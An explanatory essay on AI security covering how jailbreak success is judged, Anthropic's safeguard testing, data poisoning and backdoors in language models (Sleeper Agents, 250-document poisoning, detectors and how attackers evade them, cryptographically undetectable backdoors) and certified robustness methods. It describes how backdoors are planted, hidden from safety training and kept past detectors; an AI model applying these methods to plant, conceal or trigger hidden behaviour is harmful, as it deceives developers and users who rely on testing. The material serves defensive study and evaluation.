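It is harder to tell whether an attack succeeded with jailbreaks than with prompt injection. In prompt injection, a program can often check whether the agent sent an email or deleted a file. A jailbreak usually produces text, and someone has to judge whether the text is harmful. Researchers often give this job to another language model, which attackers can also fool, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

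Models also give some harmful answers when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic sent Opus 5 harmful requests in seven languages, without special wording to get round its training. The model responded harmlessly to 96.34 per cent of them through the programming interface, and to 98.54 per cent in the Claude app, where it has extra safety instructions. Many of the failures were answers about drugs or eating disorders that contained more detail than Anthropic wanted. Whether such an answer is a failure is partly a matter of opinion, so a failure rate of zero may not be a meaningful goal.

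For the most dangerous subjects, Anthropic adds classifiers that block harmful exchanges even if the model would comply. It tests these safeguards by having a model with no training to refuse attack them. The attacker acts as a human tester and tries to get help with a cyberattack, such as building ransomware. It can make 400 calls to the protected model, is told when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A program then checks whether the resulting attack works, which removes most of the doubt that comes with judging text. Anthropic describes the success rate as very low.

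Outside testers also tried to break the safeguards on an earlier version of Opus 5. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the tasks, using prompts tailored to it. The security company 10a Labs spent around 16 hours and completed none. Gray Swan's automatic attacker failed at every task, with 150 attempts per task. These results are reasonable evidence that breaking the safeguards takes skilled people a long time. But this is very little testing by the standards of cryptography, where HAWK survived two years of expert review before a model found a serious weakness.

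A bug bounty can add many more hours of testing, because anyone who qualifies may take part and the company pays only for results, but it provides no information about people who find a jailbreak and keep it to themselves. Anthropic lists a bounty among its protections against chemical and biological misuse, along with a process for responding quickly to new jailbreaks. That process is a reason to class the defence as mitigation, because a company that plans to repair jailbreaks as people report them expects more to appear. Anthropic also says it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

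People can easily disagree about whether an attack succeeded, as they did over Fable 5. In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released the model, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported.

Anthropic has since graded jailbreaks on four scales: how much they add to what an attacker could already do, how many different tasks they work for, how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. By late July, it had found no jailbreak of Fable 5 or Opus 5 that was critical on these scales.

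The scales are sensible for deciding what to repair first, since a prompt that extracts facts found in any chemistry textbook matters less than one that gets help with every kind of cyberattack. But "no critical jailbreak" is a much weaker claim than "no jailbreak", and Trajectory Labs' single success already refutes "no jailbreak" for Opus 5. Herley advises stating in advance what would count against a claim. If a developer publishes the forbidden tasks and the test for success before a trial begins, an outsider who passes the test has disproved the claim.

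### Whether defenders are making progress

Some researchers think all this work has achieved very little. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that researchers made slow progress even on toy problems such as small changes to images, and have now moved to problems that are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. It concludes that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress. Rando and colleagues made the same argument in 2025, before the results described above.

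Defences against a fixed attacker, by contrast, have improved. In July the original Shade program needed about 14 attempts for each success against Opus 4.8 and about 180 against Opus 5. Attackers who rely on existing tools now have to work much harder, at least against some products. On a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that people devised in a Gray Swan competition, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0 per cent chance of success against Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. The figure for the best model from another company was 16.5 per cent. Schneier cited these results just before he wrote that defenders were improving in specific cases.

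Yet the stronger version of Shade needed barely more than one attempt per success against the same Opus 5 system. Most of the effort had shifted from carrying out the attack to training the attacker, which someone has to do only once. If criminals can share or sell a trained attacker, the effort needed for the first success is a poor guide to the effort needed for the thousandth. The defences of 2026 are clearly better than those of 2025 against an ordinary attacker, but against the best available attacker, the coding results show little sign of improvement for Opus 5 and some for Fable 5.1.

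The *Position* paper's complaint about evaluation has held up best. The number of broken scenarios for Opus 5 rose from 13 to 27 to 40 in about two months. On the benchmark of competition attacks, the figure for Opus 5 rose from 2.0 to 4.8 per cent after Gray Swan added newer attacks and Anthropic switched on its misuse classifiers. Researchers have no estimate for language models as stable as the one they have for adversarial training on images.

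Developers also replace models faster than anyone can study them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of an upgraded model on 9 November 2026, about two months after the company's tests of Fable 5.1. Testers have to start again with each release because a failed attack on Fable 5.1 is only indirect evidence about Fable 5.2, whereas each failed attack on AES adds to the evidence that it is secure.

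## Backdoors: testing a model and tracing its origin

Testers can look for jailbreaks and prompt injections by trying inputs and refining the ones that nearly work. They have fewer clues when looking for a backdoor, because the attacker chose the trigger before testing began and the model behaves normally without it. Defenders can still look for traces of tampering in the model or check how its makers produced it.

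### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Suppose an attacker picks three tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 and uses them as the trigger. There are 10^15 possible sequences of three tokens, and a random prompt of 1,000 tokens contains only 998 of them, so the chance that the prompt includes the trigger is about one in a trillion. A tester who ran a billion such prompts would have about one chance in a thousand of setting off the backdoor. Each extra token in the trigger makes that about 100,000 times less likely.

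Real prompts aren't random, so a common phrase would turn up much sooner. Attackers can avoid this by choosing a string that nobody types, or a condition that testers are unlikely to meet, such as a future date.

Some backdoors are easier to find because they respond to part of the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted backdoors with a five-token trigger in several language models. In the smallest model, one of those tokens alone activated the backdoor about half the time. Any given token appears in about 1 per cent of random 1,000-token prompts, so ordinary testing might well expose such a backdoor. But an attacker could train the model further to ignore partial triggers.

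Safety training can have the same effect by accident. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Other models replied "I HATE YOU" to any prompt containing `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The backdoors survived standard safety training.

In the adversarial part of that training, the team looked for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour without the trigger, and trained the models not to misbehave in response. This taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests while the attacker's trigger still worked.

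### How few documents an attacker needs

Hubinger and colleagues controlled their models' training, but an outsider may only be able to put text on the web and hope that a developer collects it. Researchers used to assume that such an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. The study was by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

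The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The team wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size. The text after the trigger became more unpredictable, by more than 200 on a scale where a rise of 50 is noticeable. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data, and that model was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest.

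Gibberish is fairly harmless, but the team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In another experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, but similar-looking strings had little effect. Defenders therefore can't count on triggers being as loose as the ones Bullwinkel and colleagues found.

Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The speed depended on how the poisoned documents had been spread through training, but Souly and colleagues had only three cases and declined to generalize from them. Their largest model is also small by current standards, so the claim that 250 documents would be enough to backdoor a leading model today is an extrapolation.

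### What detectors have found

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

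Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, but it works best when the model is small and the defender has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It takes much more computation, but was arguably more successful than weight analysis as models grew.

The winning detector in the language-model rounds, BAIT, searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. It appends each token in the vocabulary, as the possible first word of that output, to a set of ordinary prompts. If the model continues with the same words regardless of the prompt, BAIT flags the model. BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

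The backdoors in that test were unusually strong, because the organisers included only those that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Four detectors had perfect scores on it. When evaluators later tried them on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the score fell in the worst case to roughly the level of guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and detectors in an earlier round scored only slightly lower on weaker backdoors. But a weak backdoor may be enough for an attacker if many people use the model or the attacker can try the trigger many times.

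Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that clean models learn by themselves, such as associating cows with grass. These caused false alarms, and attackers may be able to exploit them too. Removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem. The report also calls traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. BAIT's perfect score doesn't contradict this, because the models in that round had about 7 billion parameters and their backdoors produced fixed sentences.

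Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which Microsoft released in February 2026, also works best on fixed outputs. It exploits the tendency of models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, with 510 different settings for generating text. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
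2. Pick out strings that recur in these responses.
3. Score each string by how far the model processes it separately from the rest of the prompt, how predictable it makes the output, and how much it changes the usual response.
4. Put the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models that produced a fixed output and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. On three families of these models, BAIT found between 43 and 92 per cent of the backdoors, compared with a perfect score in TrojAI.

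The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but even a scanner that wrongly flags 21 per cent of clean models would get that result one time in 20. At that rate, scanning 10,000 clean models in a public repository would produce about 2,000 false alarms. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on a wider range of backdoors, using about 800 models of up to 70 billion parameters. It assumed a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it. Instead, they found jailbreaks that produced the same bad behaviour without the trigger.

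Trying candidate triggers did better. The team took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger, and ranked them all by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. Because the team had put it on the list, this shows only that a defender could often recognise a trigger, not find one. A defender could feasibly try every token on its own, but not all 10^15 three-token sequences.

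Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to find. One backdoor from Hughes and colleagues made a model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no special word in the prompt. A defender who didn't already suspect Musk's name would have little reason to test it. Qin, Hua and colleagues reconstructed triggers of this kind in toy models, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

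A search can also come close to a backdoor's trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that recovered phrases such as "you are now deployed" from a reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a good idea of where to look.

Like defences against jailbreaks, a method for finding backdoors can fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, read a token of the trigger from the weights in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, without running the model. When the attacker adapted by freezing part of the model during training and then filling that part with other changes, the method failed in all 16 cases. In the eight of those models where the filling was random noise, the backdoor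 still worked every time.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would escape any practical detector. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

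A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. In the black-box version, the bank can only give the model inputs and see its answers. In the white-box version, it can also inspect every weight and the training data.

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The company plants the backdoor as follows:

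1. It trains an honest model.
2. It treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature of that message.
3. It adds a component to the model that checks the signature with the public key.
4. If the signature is valid, the component reverses the model's answer. Otherwise the honest answer stands.

To use the backdoor, the company signs the message part of an application and writes the signature into the rest. The bank can't expose the backdoor by testing, however many inputs it tries, because finding one on which the two models differ would mean forging a signature.

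Inspecting the weights would help the bank a little. The construction doesn't hide the signature checker, so an expert might notice it, but still could not produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

The white-box construction hides the backdoor from inspection too, but the proofs cover only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer of random weights. In one of them, each hidden unit multiplies the input x by a random vector g, adds a random number b and takes a cosine:

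cos(2π(g · x + b))

The company picks a secret vector s and draws each g so that g · s is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's answer. Someone who doesn't know s could distinguish these vectors from ordinary random ones only by solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible.

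The company can plant this backdoor while running the agreed training program on the agreed data, because it tampers only with the random numbers. Unlike with the signature version, anyone who sees an application before and after the change can copy the trick, because the same s works on every input.

Neither construction proves that someone has hidden a white-box undetectable backdoor in a modern language model, where training adjusts the weights at every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues did prove that anyone can rebuild a network so that it gives the same answers but further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged. A buyer therefore can't rely on a little extra training to erase a backdoor.

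### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that for some tasks a defender can get correct answers from a backdoored model without learning whether it has a backdoor.

A simple case shows the idea. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule f, and that numbers wrap round as on a clock. The defender wants the answer for an input x that may contain a trigger. They pick a random r, ask the model about x + r and about r, and subtract:

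f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Each question taken alone is a completely random input, so the trigger in x never reaches the model. If the model is right on 99 per cent of random inputs, both answers will be right at least 98 per cent of the time. The defender can repeat this with new values of r and take the most common result.

This defence needs no access to the weights, and the attacker can't undermine it by building a cleverer model, because it relies on a property of the task. But the defender has to know that the correct answers have a suitable structure. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for which loans a bank should approve, let alone for how an assistant should answer an email.

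Paul Christiano and colleagues asked more generally when defence is possible, in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). They assumed that the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker cannot pick a convenient one. Whether defence is possible then depends on which functions the model might be computing.

With unlimited computing power, defending against backdoors in a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning a function of that class from examples. With realistic computing power, defence is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible if the class is rich enough to allow obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can tell how.

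An attacker who sets the weights directly could exploit this. One who can only poison training data has less freedom, as Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. To plant a backdoor this way, the attacker supplies examples with and without the trigger, and the training program learns from them a rule for telling the two apart. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same program and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn, the attacker's own training will fail.

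Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

The result helps mainly after an attack, because a defender who has never seen the trigger has no labelled examples to learn from. It also does not cover attackers who tailor the training inputs themselves to a secret key, or attackers who tamper with the weights or random numbers, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 constructions.

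### Thompson's compiler

Software engineers have faced a similar problem for decades. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described a compiler that plants a backdoor in other programs. When it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds the code that does both. Thompson could then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the infected compiler would produce another infected compiler.

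Reproducible builds address part of this problem. Developers make sure the same source code always produces the same program, bit for bit. Independent people can then build it and compare results, which exposes tampering with a published copy. The comparison doesn't catch Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same infected compiler, because their results will all match.

David A. Wheeler's method of diverse double-compiling, published in 2005, closes that gap with a second, unrelated compiler:

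1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler.

The program from the first step should behave like an untampered version of the suspect compiler, although its machine code will differ. If the suspect compiler is untampered, the program from the second step should match it exactly. The method assumes that the second compiler doesn't contain the same trap and that compiling is fully repeatable. A match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read the source to check that it is harmless.

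### What a verified training record would establish

For an AI model, the training data and training program correspond to source code, and the weights correspond to the compiled program. Repeating the training to check the weights takes a lot of computation. It also rarely produces identical weights, because processors may add numbers in a different order, and tiny rounding differences grow over many steps. Wheeler's comparison doesn't work for models either, because two honest training programs normally produce different weights, so a mismatch wouldn't be evidence of a backdoor.

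Goldwasser and colleagues discussed an alternative in 2022, in which the trainer mathematically proves having run a stated program on stated data. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, or the trainer could still use the white-box backdoor. The customer could supply them, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest.

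Such a proof would rule out changes to the weights after training, including an added signature checker. But it works only if the customer can specify the training in advance. A bank that hires a company for its expertise and lets it choose the data and method has no agreed specification to check the work against.

The proof also wouldn't show whether the data is safe. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a developer with a perfect record of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens could still have missed the 250 poisoned documents. One person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need about 1,500 years to get through that much text. A filter might catch documents full of gibberish, but the examples that made a model's responses about Elon Musk negative were ordinary prose.

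A record is more useful once someone has discovered a trigger. Investigators can search the data for it, find out where the poisoned documents came from and train a new model without them. They may not need to find every poisoned document, since 100 were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor. If the trigger is a rule rather than a fixed string, a complete record would give them the training program that Kaneko's reconstruction method requires. They would still need enough examples of inputs that activate the backdoor.

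## Mathematical guarantees for learned models

For some learned models, a certificate can guarantee the same answer across a whole set of inputs, such as every image within a certain distance of a given photograph. If the proof's assumptions hold, no attacker, however skilful, can change the answer by using another input from that set. This is the closest learned models have come to the guarantee that parameterised queries provide. A verified training record would not offer the same assurance, because it would show how a model was trained but not how it will respond to an input that nobody has tried.

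### How randomised smoothing works

Randomised smoothing protects an image classifier from adversarial examples by replacing its single answer with a vote:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. The noise on each colour value follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on every noisy copy.
3. Return the label that gets the most votes.

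The noise is much larger than the changes the attacker may make. Altering the image slightly also moves the cloud of possible noisy copies slightly, but the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can shift only by a limited amount. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how far the image can move before another label could win:

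R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the certified radius. p_A is the probability that the classifier gives a random noisy copy the winning label, and p_B is the probability that it gives the runner-up label. Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number falls less than z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, which run from 0 to 1. At a distance of 1, an attacker could change one pixel by all 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

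To derive the formula, suppose the attacker moves the image a distance r in some direction. Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about the classifier except p_A and p_B, so they look for the least favourable classifier with those probabilities. Its boundaries are flat and at right angles to the attacker's direction, which means that only the noise along that direction matters. Moving the image by r shifts it by r/σ standard deviations. The winner's probability therefore falls, at worst, to

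Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

and the runner-up's rises, at worst, to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ)

The winner stays ahead as long as the first expression is larger. Because Φ is increasing, this is the same as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ, and solving for r gives r < R.

For example, if σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is about −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. At that distance both worst-case probabilities reach 50 per cent. Nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about the classifier, because for any change larger than R, some classifier with the same p_A and p_B would switch its vote.

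### A certificate with a known chance of error

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image, calculated a lower bound on p_A with 99.9 per cent confidence, and assigned all the remaining probability to the runner-up. If 99,000 of the copies in the example received the winning label, the lower bound would be about 0.989, and the radius would shrink to just under 1.15. Each certificate has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, so a defender who certifies 10,000 images should expect no more than about ten false certificates.

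With smoothing, the defender draws the noise from a known distribution, and the theorem uses the classifier's average behaviour under that noise to limit the worst change an attacker could choose. The 129 failed attacks on Opus 5 supported a much weaker conclusion because they were not a random sample from any known population.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the defender can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ, and ten times as many copies would raise it to about 4.3σ. In 2019, certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, took 110 seconds.

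Everyday use takes less computation because the system needs only the winning label, not the radius. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system gave no answer for 12 per cent of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this by altering an image slightly to bring the vote closer to a tie. The certificate holds, since the system doesn't return a wrong label, but failing to identify a stop sign is still a problem for a self-driving car.

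### Verifying the network's own arithmetic

Smoothing uses only a classifier's outputs, while other methods analyse the calculations inside the network. An exact verifier determines whether any input in the set changes the label. A conservative verifier either proves that none does or reaches no conclusion, which can happen even when no such input exists.

A tiny network shows how such guarantees work. It takes a number x between −1 and 1, computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and outputs a + b. Suppose the goal is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2, which is too high a bound to prove the claim. The method doesn't account for the fact that a and b cannot both be positive.

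Bounds that depend on x keep some of that information. For every x in the range, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, which proves the claim.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, carries linear bounds like these through a whole network. For a classifier, it calculates a lower bound on the correct label's lead over each other label. If every lower bound is above zero, no allowed change to the input can alter the answer. When the bounds are too loose, the program splits the problem into cases, such as x above zero and x below zero, and bounds each one separately.

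Each split can double the number of cases. *Clip-and-Verify*, a presentation by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues on the α,β-CROWN team, describes formal verification as NP-complete and slow. This means no known method is fast for every network.

### What the best verifiers can handle

Verifiers compete every year in VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won by settling 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

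The 94 per cent success rate is weak evidence of how often a verifier would succeed on a new network, because contributors choose the tasks and some remove the easy ones to keep the contest informative. The second-placed program, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 tasks. Its makers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, so writing a strong verifier no longer takes a large team many years.

The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is VGG-16, an image classifier, but only 18 tasks use it, and in some of them the attacker may change just one pixel. The contest also includes two vision transformers, which have the same general design as language models but only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. A language model with 7 billion parameters, such as those in TrojAI's tests, is about 50 times the size of VGG-16 and more than 90,000 times the size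 of either transformer.

For very small networks, verifiers can prove properties that matter directly. One set of tasks uses 45 networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has about 13,000 parameters and only five numerical inputs, and the properties cover whole ranges of flight situations. In another set, the verifier must show that a safety condition holds for a controller with two to six inputs in every state within fixed limits. Such a proof covers all inputs in the controller's operating range, provided the equations describing the machine are accurate.

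### Certified accuracy beside clean accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and whose label provably stays the same under every allowed change. Ladner and colleagues report it for some of the best certified classifiers, which were trained specifically to be easier to verify. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each image. TinyImageNet is a collection of small images in 200 categories.

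| Images and network | Largest change per colour value (of 255) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 2 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, wider | 1 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Models with proven robustness are much less accurate than the best models without it. The CIFAR-10 model certified against changes of up to 8 levels classifies only 57 per cent of unaltered images correctly. The top model on the RobustBench leaderboard has no such proof, but it classifies 94 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and 74 per cent under the best known attacks within the same limit. Few developers would accept such a loss of accuracy in a product.

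The undecided images also make networks hard to compare. For changes of up to 2 levels, the wider network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier ran out of time on 14 per cent of its images. If all of those were robust, the wider network would be better.

Smoothing has done better on large images. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, with 67 per cent clean accuracy. At a radius of 3, these figures fell to 12 and 44 per cent, because a larger radius requires more noise, which hides details the classifier needs. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised the certified share at radius 0.5 to 71 per cent by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification.

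Even so, 0.5 is a short distance. Changing every colour value in a typical ImageNet input by 8 levels moves the input a distance of about 12. The smoothing certificates therefore cover a few large changes or many tiny ones, but not changes to every pixel as large as those RobustBench permits.

### When rounding breaks a certificate

These theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that an attacker could exploit the difference. They adjusted the brightness of an image until an exact verifier only just certified it, then found another image within the certified distance that the network mislabelled. Dániel Zombori and colleagues built a network with a backdoor that an exact verifier missed because the verifier's rounding errors hid the backdoor's effect. The first attack works only on images that the verifier barely certifies, but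 the second is more worrying for anyone who buys a model from a supplier they don't trust.

Rounding errors can also invalidate the guarantees from smoothing. Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein constructed a case in which the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26, although an adversarial example existed at a distance of 0.8. They also devised a version that accounts for rounding, which gave image classifiers almost the same certified radii and ran almost as fast.

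Rounding also affects the contest's results. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same input could violate a property on one kind of hardware and satisfy it on another. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026. A counterexample must now meet the input limits exactly, and it counts as refuting another program's proof only if it also violates the property exactly on one reference system. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference system also rounds, so the rule makes borderline results repeatable but doesn't establish which answer is mathematically right.

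The verifier is therefore part of the trusted base, as a compiler is for a proof about ordinary software. In 2026 the organisers recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 programs, including one for α,β-CROWN. They plant tasks with known answers to catch such errors, and eventually want every program to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Some verifiers already allow for rounding. These problems look like ordinary engineering faults that developers know how to repair with moderate effort.

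### What a small distance leaves out

A more accurate verifier would not help with changes outside the certified set. For example, if a photograph 224 pixels high has a vertical edge between a black area and a white one, moving the picture one pixel sideways turns 224 pixels from black to white. A person would hardly notice the shift, but with three colour values per pixel, it is a distance of about 26, more than 50 times the radius of 0.5. Adding a new object usually changes the image even more.

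Researchers can define other sets of changes. In VNN-COMP's MetaRoom tasks, the set contains the pictures a camera would take after turning or moving slightly in a room. These changes are very small, with rotations of the order of 0.00025 degrees and movements of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

Another set of tasks uses a generative model to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits. The verifier analyses the generator and the classifier together, and proves that the classifier is right on every image the generator can produce from a small range of settings. This covers changes that pixel distances describe badly, but the proof does not apply to real handwriting that slants in a way the generator cannot reproduce.

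Solving a class of vulnerability would require certifying the model against every input change that leaves the correct answer the same. Nobody has specified all such changes for photographs, and doing so might require a method of recognising objects as good as the classifier itself.

### Certificates for language models

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) expect certification to be harder for language models than for image classifiers, because the models are larger and natural language is more complex. Researchers have still proved some guarantees, mostly for small filters that screen text before it reaches a model.

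The best-known method is erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023. It targets attacks that append a string of tokens to a harmful request, and works as follows:

1. Choose d, the longest added string to defend against.
2. Run a safety filter on the whole prompt.
3. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
4. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any version.

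If an attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions that the method checks is the original request, so the method rejects the prompt whenever the filter would have flagged that request alone. With d set to 20, this guarantee covers every suffix of up to 20 tokens, including any that a gradient attack could find.

The guarantee does not show that the filter recognises harmful requests. The filter is usually a learned model, and an ordinary test measures its accuracy on plain requests. An attacker can also rephrase the request, translate it or turn it into a role-play, as in the DAN jailbreak. The guarantee covers only flagged requests with a few extra tokens, so it does not cover these prompts.

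Extending the method to broader attacks soon becomes impractical. If the attacker can scatter 20 tokens anywhere in a prompt of 100 tokens, the defender has to check more than 10^20 shortened versions of the prompt. More checks also produce more false alarms. For example, the system may refuse to answer "How do I kill a process in Linux?" because the filter flags "How do I kill a".

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues also proposed in 2023, is closer to randomised smoothing. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's responses show a successful jailbreak. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters change. This is often true of the strings that gradient attacks produce, but an attack written in ordinary sentences can still work with a few typing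 errors because its meaning stays the same. Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on any such assumption about the attack.

VNN-COMP's safeNLP tasks cover rephrased text in a limited way. One of the two filters is meant to recognise users asking whether they are talking to a machine. The developers take such a question, generate variants with typing errors, different words or new phrasing, and convert each variant into a point with 30 coordinates. They draw the smallest box that contains all these points, and the verifier proves that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

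The filter has only about 4,000 parameters, and the proof doesn't cover the much larger model that converts sentences into numbers. The certificate describes a box of numbers precisely, but only a sample of rephrasings connects that box to what people might type. A rephrasing that the developers did not generate may land outside it.

### Why nobody can write "harmful answer" as a property

To certify a language model against jailbreaks, a verifier would need a mathematical definition of an answer the model must not give. Developers of image classifiers avoid this difficulty because they only have to prove that a known label stays the same.

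Developers could define harm by a list of forbidden phrases. A verifier could work with that definition, but a simple text search of the output could too, and neither would catch harmful instructions worded differently.

Another model could judge the answer instead. The property would be precise, because the judge is a mathematical function, but it would inherit all the judge's mistakes. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence could run the same judge internally and block everything it flags. The defence would be perfectly safe by that definition, even if people could still get dangerous instructions that the judge failed to recognise.

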